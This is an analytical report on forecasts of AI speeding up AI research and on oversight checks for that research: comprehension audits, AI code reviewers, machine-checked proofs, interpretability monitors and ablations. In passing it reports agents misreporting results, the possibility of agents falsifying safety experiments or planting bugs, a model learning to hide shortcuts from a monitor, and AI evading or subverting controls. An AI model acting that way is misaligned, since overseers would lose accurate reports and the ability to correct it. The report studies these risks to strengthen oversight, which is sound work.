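In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast of METR's "time horizon" that looked too low seven weeks later. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how many hours a human expert would need, that a model completes about half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by the end of 2026. Cotra guessed 24, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but it had few tasks that long, so the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since the previous model, while the high end is already above the 40 hours Cotra had used as a high estimate for December.

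A year earlier, the error was instead to expect too much progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but they did not. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, but there were no very large jumps.

Underestimates of AI progress have been more common than overestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted for the next six months generally took between six and 18 months. Progress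 sped up during the period Todd scored, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have done well, and company leaders won't necessarily be the best guides to 2027.

### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period.

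The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that post-training was the most likely to speed up and that much faster growth in physical computing was unlikely.

METR also asked how certain discoveries would change these answers. If AI systems did better than people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement would disappear. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. The expert group thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

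The groups disagreed much more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when the forecasts assumed a threefold acceleration.

The question stays open until the end of 2028, but the event now looks considerably more likely than either group thought. METR measured a doubling at Anthropic, not a tripling, but its baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models arrived and raised the pace. Anthropic's present pace could be more than three times that of 2018 to 2024. That pace would still have to last two years, and an index score is only a rough guide to effective compute.

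The acceleration also came before the event the forecasters had treated as informative. The two rejected papers in the Kirgis study suggest that AI was not yet beating people at open-ended research in mid-2026, but Anthropic's pace had probably already increased a great deal.

METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

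### *AI 2027* and the models that followed it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of AI speeding up its own development, moves from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at essentially everything) during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they also thought these developments could take much longer. Readers often mistook 2027 for the central forecast.

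*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers with events and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75% in July, when more data were available. The figure is an average, and progress differed widely between measures. The scenario predicted that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

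Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced the scenario with a mathematical model. The first version used METR's time horizons to predict when AI could take over coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two serious weaknesses of this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an AI system needs to replace a company's programmers, and people disagree about whether the trend should steepen as models improve. Lifland and his colleagues now prefer to extrapolate uplift minus one, the extra work AI makes possible. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive, uplift is 1.5x and the extra part is 0.5. If the extra part doubles at regular intervals, uplift rises to 2x, then 3x, then 5x.

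That August update barely changed their dates, but METR's assessment less than three months later changed them dramatically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the assessment to mean that progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's figures imply roughly the same, since a pace of 2 with AI and 1.2 without it gives a ratio of 1.67. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

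They estimate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although progress on the scenario's other measures was behind schedule in July. A scenario can therefore overestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise while underestimating how much AI will help research.

Using several methods, the group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

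| Method | Date | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 | The present pace continues without speeding up |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own uplift correctly, and it grows exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate |
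| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | The model is right apart from its settings |

These methods support one another less than the similar dates suggest, because they rely heavily on the same data from one company. The last method is also the most doubtful, because discarding the simulations that don't fit can correct only a model's settings, and its equations may also be wrong when something happens that it gave less than a 4% chance. Requiring the simulations to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May gives a later date. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly conclude why the model had failed.

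### Why trend lines fail when the pace changes

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will have made as much progress as four years would bring at the old pace.

| Assumption | Four years of old progress takes | Ten years of old progress takes |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace returns at once | 4 years | 10 years |
| The pace stays doubled for one year, then returns to normal | 3 years | 9 years |
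| The pace stays doubled | 2 years | 5 years |
| The pace is doubled now and doubles again every year | 1.25 years | 2.2 years |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. In the last row, the pace after t years is 2 × 2^t, so the progress made in T years is

2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

Setting this equal to 4 gives 2^T = 2.39, so T is about 1.25. The third row depends only on METR's estimate and the assumption that the new pace lasts. The last row also assumes that the feedback loop stays strong enough to double the pace every year, which nobody has shown. Compared with the third row, that assumption shortens the time needed for four years' worth of progress by nine months, and for ten years' worth by almost three years.

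Forecasters can't quickly tell from data whether the pace of progress has doubled once or will keep doubling. On an index that used to rise 10 points a year, a pace that doubled once would add 10 points in the next six months, and one that kept doubling every year would add 12. Claude Mythos Preview alone was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, so a 2-point difference could easily come from one unusual model. After a full year, the gains would be 20 and 29 points, a difference that is much easier to see, but by then the faster pace would be four times the original.

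Forecasts based on past data can be too low when progress is speeding up. If scores rose 10 points one year and 20 the next, a straight line through both years rises about 15 points a year, which is slower than the current pace. A line through only the latest year has the right slope but is based on few models. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) therefore advises people to prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for it not arriving then.

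### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Cotra argues that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She reasons that researchers already get about ten times as much done, and that better models will raise this further. This is a more extreme version of the last row of the table, so it depends on whether improvements become too hard to find and whether chips become the limit. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

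In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd reaches a similar date by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation ratings, according to which Claude led 26% of the work in August. He projects that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This method avoids the difficulty of measuring capabilities on an index, but the ratings are subjective, and the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

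In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. Computers can check proofs, so this progress is stronger evidence about tasks with clear answers than about choosing what to research.

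Ege Erdil remains more sceptical. He has long argued that automating research effort won't bring enormous progress by itself. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. A 20% chance is still high for a sceptic to give to something that could happen within about two years.

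*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the early dates. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that does excellent AI research to AI that surpasses experts in everything. METR's assessment doesn't address that step, which may need data from outside AI research.

To test the large uplifts that staff report, Tadepalli also asks how much compute a company would give up to keep its AI. In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 7 times as fast multiplies research output by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91% of experiment compute would reduce output by the same factor, so a company should be willing to lose up to that much to keep its AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute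 to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this implies that the newest models make researchers only about 1.3 times as fast as they would be with GPT-5.2.

This is a useful check on staff surveys, but GPT-5.2 was already a capable model, so the answer leaves out any uplift it provided. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be a little higher. The essay adds that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, which would be surprising if stronger internal models were giving OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage.

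*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those at Google. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 110. OpenAI's internal task length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, so they were wrong about the growth rate as well as the level. A constant ratio would have mattered less. The comparison is good evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, since AI can speed up research a lot by doing many short tasks.

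### Which measurements would give warning

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for tracking automated research, including leading indicators, which change before the pace of progress does, and lagging ones, which change afterwards. They class capability tests as leading indicators, because an AI system must be able to do a task before a company can hand that task to it. Measures of actual use change next, and a capability index such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's changes last.

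| Metric | Timing | Published examples | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on AI research tasks | Leading | Anthropic, METR, Epoch AI | Models reach the top of the scale; test tasks are tidier than real ones |
| Trials of people with and without AI | Leading, but slow to run | METR | People who benefit most may refuse to work without AI |
| Staff surveys | During the change | Anthropic, OpenAI | People misjudge their own speed, and the wording affects answers |
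| How researchers spend their time | During the change | OpenAI | More checking can mean better oversight or worse agents |
| How a company divides its computing power | During the change | OpenAI, in part; Epoch AI's estimates | Chips can move for reasons unrelated to AI assistance |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing instead of staff | During or after | OpenAI, for agent use against labour costs | The share rises if chips simply become more expensive |
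| Number of researchers | Lagging | Outside estimates | Companies may hire more people because AI makes each more productive |

Kinniment and colleagues found that tests, which should give the earliest warning, are becoming less useful just when forecasters need them most. Surveys did give a warning in 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic's researchers put their median uplift at 2x in February, and that the figure for Mythos Preview soon afterwards was 4x. Todd and Greenblatt had good reasons to discount these figures, since METR's trials had shown that people judge their own speed badly. Greenblatt's estimate was 1.6x, which implied overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Even if that was right in the spring, the rapid rise in the answers was informative, because a survey that always exaggerates by the same factor still shows how fast uplift is growing.

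OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't be as fast as the growth in its figures on code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Its November update adds a capability index, which lets readers compare growth in activity with growth in results. If the number of experiments triples but the index keeps rising at its old rate, the extra experiments are probably adding little to capability.

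Four other metrics concern oversight: how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, how often they subvert controls, and how many errors a later review finds. These metrics could show that people are losing control of the work even if capabilities are growing steadily. But a fall in recorded incidents may mean either that agents are behaving better or that people are catching fewer incidents. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI makes more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

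Todd suggests tracking the price of computing, which companies can't keep secret. Renting a high-end chip costs about $2 an hour. Prices have usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. If AI workers become nearly as useful as people, companies' bids should push the price up towards the roughly $50 an hour that an American office worker earns. A shortage of chips would also raise prices, so this indicator is useful only alongside other measures.

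### Forecasting without the best evidence

Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have only METR's judgement and a few public data series. Forecasters all extrapolate from this material, so if METR's estimate is too high, all their forecasts will be too early. They also can't tell which limit on the feedback loop is closest, and that determines whether a doubled pace will hold, fade or double again.

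Secrecy can also make a forecast jump when nothing new has happened. Much of the acceleration that the AI Futures Project learned about in November had already happened by August, when it left its dates almost unchanged. Anthropic's public report that month put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but according to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A forecaster who read "less than two" as 1.3 would have based their forecast on far too slow a pace.

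Forecasters should therefore use wider ranges, because even the current speedup is uncertain. METR considers both 1.3x and 3x plausible, so four years of progress at the old rate would take between 1.3 and 3.1 years at a steady pace. Any feedback, slowdown or new technique widens that range further. Forecasts need a long tail on the slow side as much as on the fast side, since the same data are compatible with Anthropic having partly caught up with its competitors.

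Forecasters should state how much they expect AI progress to speed up further AI research, and give each step its own probability. Someone who gives a 60% chance to superhuman AI researchers in 2027, and a 50% chance that such systems, if built, would surpass experts in every other field by the end of that year, should put the second milestone at 30%. Other forecasters can then see whether they disagree about chips, ideas or data from outside AI research.

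Finally, a forecaster can decide in advance what would change the forecast. On the index that used to rise 10 points a year, a gain of about 10 points next year would suggest that the acceleration has faded, 20 that it is steady, and nearly 30 that it is compounding. Tadepalli complains that people have revised their forecasts asymmetrically since METR's assessment. Setting the conditions beforehand makes it harder to accept a fast result as proof while dismissing a slow one as noise.

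## Which checks can keep up with automated research?

Nobody can reliably forecast when AI research will speed up again, so companies need checks that would still work at twice the present pace. Agents already produce more than people can read, and some of the changes they find would stay unexplained even if people read every line. Automated reviewers, proofs and random audits can handle much of this output. The tools for unexplained changes are weaker, and none can establish that a model is safe.

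### What developers should understand

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four safeguards for companies that automate their research. The recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and how they establish that the systems are safe.
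2. They should have robust tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
4. They should have strong enough security to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The first two should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Kwa estimates a 2.5x uplift at Anthropic, which means the staff would do 40% of their present work without agents. Half the staff would do about 50% with agents, so by this estimate Anthropic has already passed that point.

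The first recommendation is that people should fully understand how their models are developed, which takes more than a record of the facts, and should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An agent with aims of its own could falsify a safety experiment or plant a bug, and a second agent with the same aims could approve the result. But the paper offers no test of whether a company's staff fully understand how its models are developed.

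The available checks differ in what they can find and how much human time they need.

| Check | What it can detect | Human time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | Work that none of the responsible people can explain | About 50 hours per audit | Covers only a sample; doesn't require anyone to explain the model itself |
| AI code review | Recognisable faults in any change | Little, apart from dealing with warnings | The reviewer may miss what the writer missed |
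| Machine-checked proof | Any violation of an exactly stated property | Deciding what to prove | The property may be wrong, or nobody may know how to state it |
| Interpretability (studying a model's internal activity) | Signs of trouble that the model's output doesn't show | Expert time to build tools and investigate alarms | Misses, false alarms and partial explanations |
| Removing changes one at a time | Which change causes a measured effect | Little; chips are the main cost | Changes interact, and some effects go unmeasured |

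### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly, with something like the oral examination for a doctorate.

1. The auditors choose a contribution, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. It may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.
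2. The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible. They may use AI to prepare, but they have to understand the work well enough to conduct the examination themselves.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, lasting up to about ninety minutes. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers.
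4. The auditors grade the contributors' understanding and write a report, which the contributors can appeal.

Between them, the contributors need to thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process they followed, and to know the findings and analysis well. They need to know only as much about the model's internals and the causes of its behaviour as the industry in general does.

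The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and must close it by a deadline. A single critical gap results in failure. The company must then pause all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the contribution until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and the company rolls back the affected releases. The results must not affect anyone's performance review, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

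The fictional program that filled in missing scores with the median shows how an examination might go. The team lead describes the program correctly and justifies its scoring, but wrongly answers a follow-up question about training runs that stop early. A colleague finds the mistake by reading the code. Nobody knows whether a run that stopped early has ever been selected, so the team fails. The program had passed its automated tests, and a person had reviewed every change.

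In a second invented case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, repeats the test and reports only the second run. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first run and forgot to report the anomaly in the bug tracker, but still passes the audit by explaining what happened and what remains unknown. An audit can therefore pass bad research if people understand it. Bodkin and colleagues chose this rule so that a failure would always mean a loss of understanding, and so that people could admit mistakes.

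Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work. If a share f of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 0.01. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

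| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits needed hardly depends on how much work the company produces. If agents made eight times as many contributions and the same share would fail, the same number of audits would be enough, but people trying to read everything would have about eight times as much to read.

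But random audits that are likely to find one failure can still miss most of the others. If a company makes 1,000 contributions a quarter and 5% of them would fail an audit, 90 random audits will find four or five of the 50 on average. A clean record is also weak evidence when the sample is small. Even if a tenth of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would all pass about one time in six. Auditors can improve their chances by also picking work that looks risky, such as work from a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers write fewer comments per line.

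Staff might also have an agent coach them for the examination. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and contributors must disclose when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. If coaching still hid half the failures, the company would need about twice as many audits for the same 99% chance (35 instead of 17, and 182 instead of 90).

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months and take about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting onboarding. At that rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors. A frontier company could afford that many but might struggle to find them. The auditors would need expert knowledge, prolonged access to the company's code and real independence. However, the few organisations that do similar work mostly depend on companies choosing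 to let them in.

No AI company has tried these audits yet. Nobody knows whether two auditors would grade the same answers alike, or whether expecting an audit would make people study their agents' work more carefully. A pilot could show fairly quickly whether auditors agree. If it found no gaps in the staff's understanding, they might understand their work, or the examination might have been too easy.

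The most important limitation, which is deliberate, is that contributors don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does. A team that adopted SwiGLU in 2020 could have passed by describing the new layer, the tests and the results, and a team whose agents find an unexplained improvement every week could pass the same way.

### AI reviewers

An automated reviewer can read every change, however many there are. Anthropic says its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, and that very good engineers had missed those bugs.

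The figure may not apply to research code. A bug that makes a safety test slightly too easy may never be noticed, so it would not have been in the sample, whereas a bug that crashes a website causes an incident. Anthropic also describes the code in the sample as its engineers' work, while Claude now writes most of the code the reviewer reads. A reviewer may be worse at finding faults in code written by another copy of the same model.

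Suppose each reviewer catches a third of all bugs. Three reviewers whose mistakes were independent would together miss (2/3)³, or about 30%, and catch the other 70%, while three with identical blind spots would still catch only a third. Shared mistakes seem especially likely when the original request was ambiguous, because a copy of the model that wrote the code may misinterpret the request in the same way and approve the code.

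Copies of a model don't miss all the same things, though. In the Kirgis study, the main agent caught all five cases where agents working under it had misreported results. A model from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the code, but a company may not want a competitor's model to read its code.

A company can measure the problem. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether the usual oversight catches it. The company could also plant ordinary bugs, half written by Claude and half by people. If the reviewer caught fewer of Claude's, the company could use the difference to estimate roughly how much the reviewer shares Claude's blind spots. Chan and colleagues also recommend studying errors that earlier reviews missed,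 although they expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can give people certainty about code that nobody has read. Someone states a property in a formal language, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". An AI system then writes a proof that the code has the property, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the AI system needn't be trustworthy, because if it makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the system has to try again.

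Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of proof in the language Lean. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 18 working years to read them. But the theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's software checks the proof, so people only have to check that the Lean version of this sentence, with the definitions it uses, means what they intend.

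Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on similar work with the company Theorem, this time on ordinary software. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that normally look for failures by feeding the libraries many generated inputs. The proofs establish that, for inputs under 64 MB, these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2⁵⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, far too many for ordinary testing to cover.

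The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system. It doesn't cover faults in real chips or parts of a library that the test programs never use. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that any checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but Wayne (2026), who has long taught one verification method, raises a similar objection in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. He notes that people need to come up with a property before they can verify it.

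For the fictional experiment program, a useful property to prove would be "a run that stopped early is never selected". Any attempt to prove it would have failed and exposed the fault. But someone would have had to think of asking whether the property held, and the team was confident that it already knew the answer.

Nobody knows how to state "this model is safe" as such a property. A theorem about a program has to define exactly which outputs are acceptable for each input. A language model accepts almost any text, and whether its answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same explanation of a security flaw can help one person fix it and another exploit it. A formal definition of safety would therefore have to describe much of the world outside the program. Narrower properties are easy to state but rule out very little. For example, a model proven never to produce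 a particular dangerous sentence could still reword it.

Proofs are more useful for the software around a model, such as the code that sets agents' permissions or keeps test questions out of the training data. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the new interest in proofs partly to the gap that AI agents leave in people's understanding of their programs. A proof makes that gap less dangerous, but people still won't know how the rest of the program works.

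### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from the activity inside its network. If they could do this completely, people could see what an unexplained change had done to a model, including effects no one had thought to test for.

The leading interpretability teams no longer make fully understanding neural networks their main goal. Anthropic's team spent years working towards this by breaking networks down into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's team had announced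 a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As more of the thinking takes place inside the network, people and AI reviewers who read only the text will miss more of it.

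A monitor that reads an agent's internal activity can run on every step the agent takes, but someone has to investigate its alarms. Suppose agents take a million steps a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, the company needs about 20 people working on them full time. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

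Companies also have to be careful about training a model not to set off such a monitor. The model might learn to hide the warning sign but keep the behaviour, much as a Gemini model stopped mentioning some of its shortcuts when Google accidentally penalised it for discussing them.

### Removing changes one at a time

Researchers can find out what a change does, without knowing why it works, by training a model without it. Testing thirty changes this way takes 31 training runs, one with all the changes and thirty that each leave one out. If each run uses 1% as much compute as the full run, the whole test uses 31% as much. Agents can do most of the work, so the main drawback is that the tests tie up chips researchers could otherwise use to look for the next improvement.

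The method works well when a single cause has an obvious effect. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days.

Removing changes one at a time can give misleading results when the changes interact. Suppose a model scores 50 without changes A and B, 60 with both and 59 with either one alone. Removing either change lowers the score by 1 point, so adding the two losses suggests that the pair contributes 2 points, when it contributes 10. If each change works only together with the other, removing either one lowers the score by 10 points, and the losses add up to 20.

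Both patterns seem to occur in practice. The improvements measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* overlapped. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says that each new compute multiplier has a positive effect on the earlier ones. If so, removing one change also weakens the others, so the test overstates what that change contributes on its own.

Researchers can't test every combination of changes, but they can save time by removing changes in groups. If one of thirty changes causes a fault, they can remove half of them, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the set that could contain the cause. This takes about five runs. The method can fail if two changes each cause the fault alone, because removing one leaves the other in place. Small runs can also miss an effect that appears only at full size.

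More basically, the test shows only what somebody measures. Most companies would look at benchmark scores, but after each removal they could also check how often the model misreports its results or takes shortcuts. This takes many attempts when the behaviour is rare. To tell a model that misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks from one that does so in 0.2%, testers would need roughly 20,000 attempts with each model, and even then they would be comparing about 20 cases with 40.

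### Which combination covers what

A company could have AI reviewers read every change, and could plant faults in some changes to find out how far to trust the reviewers. It could require proofs for the few programs whose job people can state exactly, especially those that control agents' permissions or decide which model other teams receive. Random audits would show whether people still understood the rest. The human time needed for audits grows much more slowly than the amount of code, although more code would also mean more warnings to investigate and more properties to specify. Together, these checks would go a long way towards meeting the first recommendation of Clymer and colleagues, provided that the audits work, which has not been tested.

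For changes that nobody can explain, the best available combination of checks is to test the model's behaviour with and without each important change and to monitor its internal activity. The tests can connect a known problem to its cause, while monitoring may reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Both could still miss a rare trait that results from several changes together and appears only in the full-sized model. More audits or proofs wouldn't help find such a trait, because they check people's understanding and the surrounding software.

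Companies could at least find out how much they depend on such changes. Auditors will already be asking contributors to explain each change, so they could also record how often the only reason given is that the score went up.

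## When should development slow down, and who decides?

When checks show that something has gone wrong, each company at present mostly decides for itself whether to continue development, under a safety policy that it wrote. These policies set a level of AI-driven acceleration at which the company must take extra precautions. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, after METR had twice found fault with the company's reasoning about automated research.

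### How company policies define the threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July 2026, sets the threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained in the past. It applies whether Anthropic observes that pace or only expects it, as long as AI is plausibly the cause. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year on a capability index. A company gaining 17 points a year would still meet the threshold if it expected its next models to raise the pace to 20. Counting expected progress makes sense for a warning, because a company that waited for proof would need about a year of data.

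The February version was less clear. It referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which Anthropic later acknowledged could be read as doubling either the growth of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. The intended meaning is the growth of capabilities, which is much harder to double. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes about ten times the labour, and Anthropic's staff were already reporting a fourfold uplift in March.

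The choice of baseline also matters. If the index rose 5 points a year until 2024 and 10 points a year once reasoning models arrived, doubling the older rate gives 10 points a year, a pace the company had already reached, while doubling the fastest rate gives 20.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable policies, but they define the danger differently. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

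| Policy and level | What counts | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D threshold | Progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Meet a high standard of security |
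| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and review the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
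| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stronger security |

The same speed-up can therefore cross one company's threshold and be well below another's. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a generation of progress in four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, it would take about ten weeks.

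The consequences differ even more. OpenAI's higher level calls for a halt, and Anthropic's policy used to contain something similar. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped the rule in February 2026, and one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that at the automated-research threshold, the company now commits to pursue goals from a public roadmap, which it calls "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic does not have to slow down when it meets the threshold.

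### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's May review agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic's staff survey had weaknesses, and the company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before that point.

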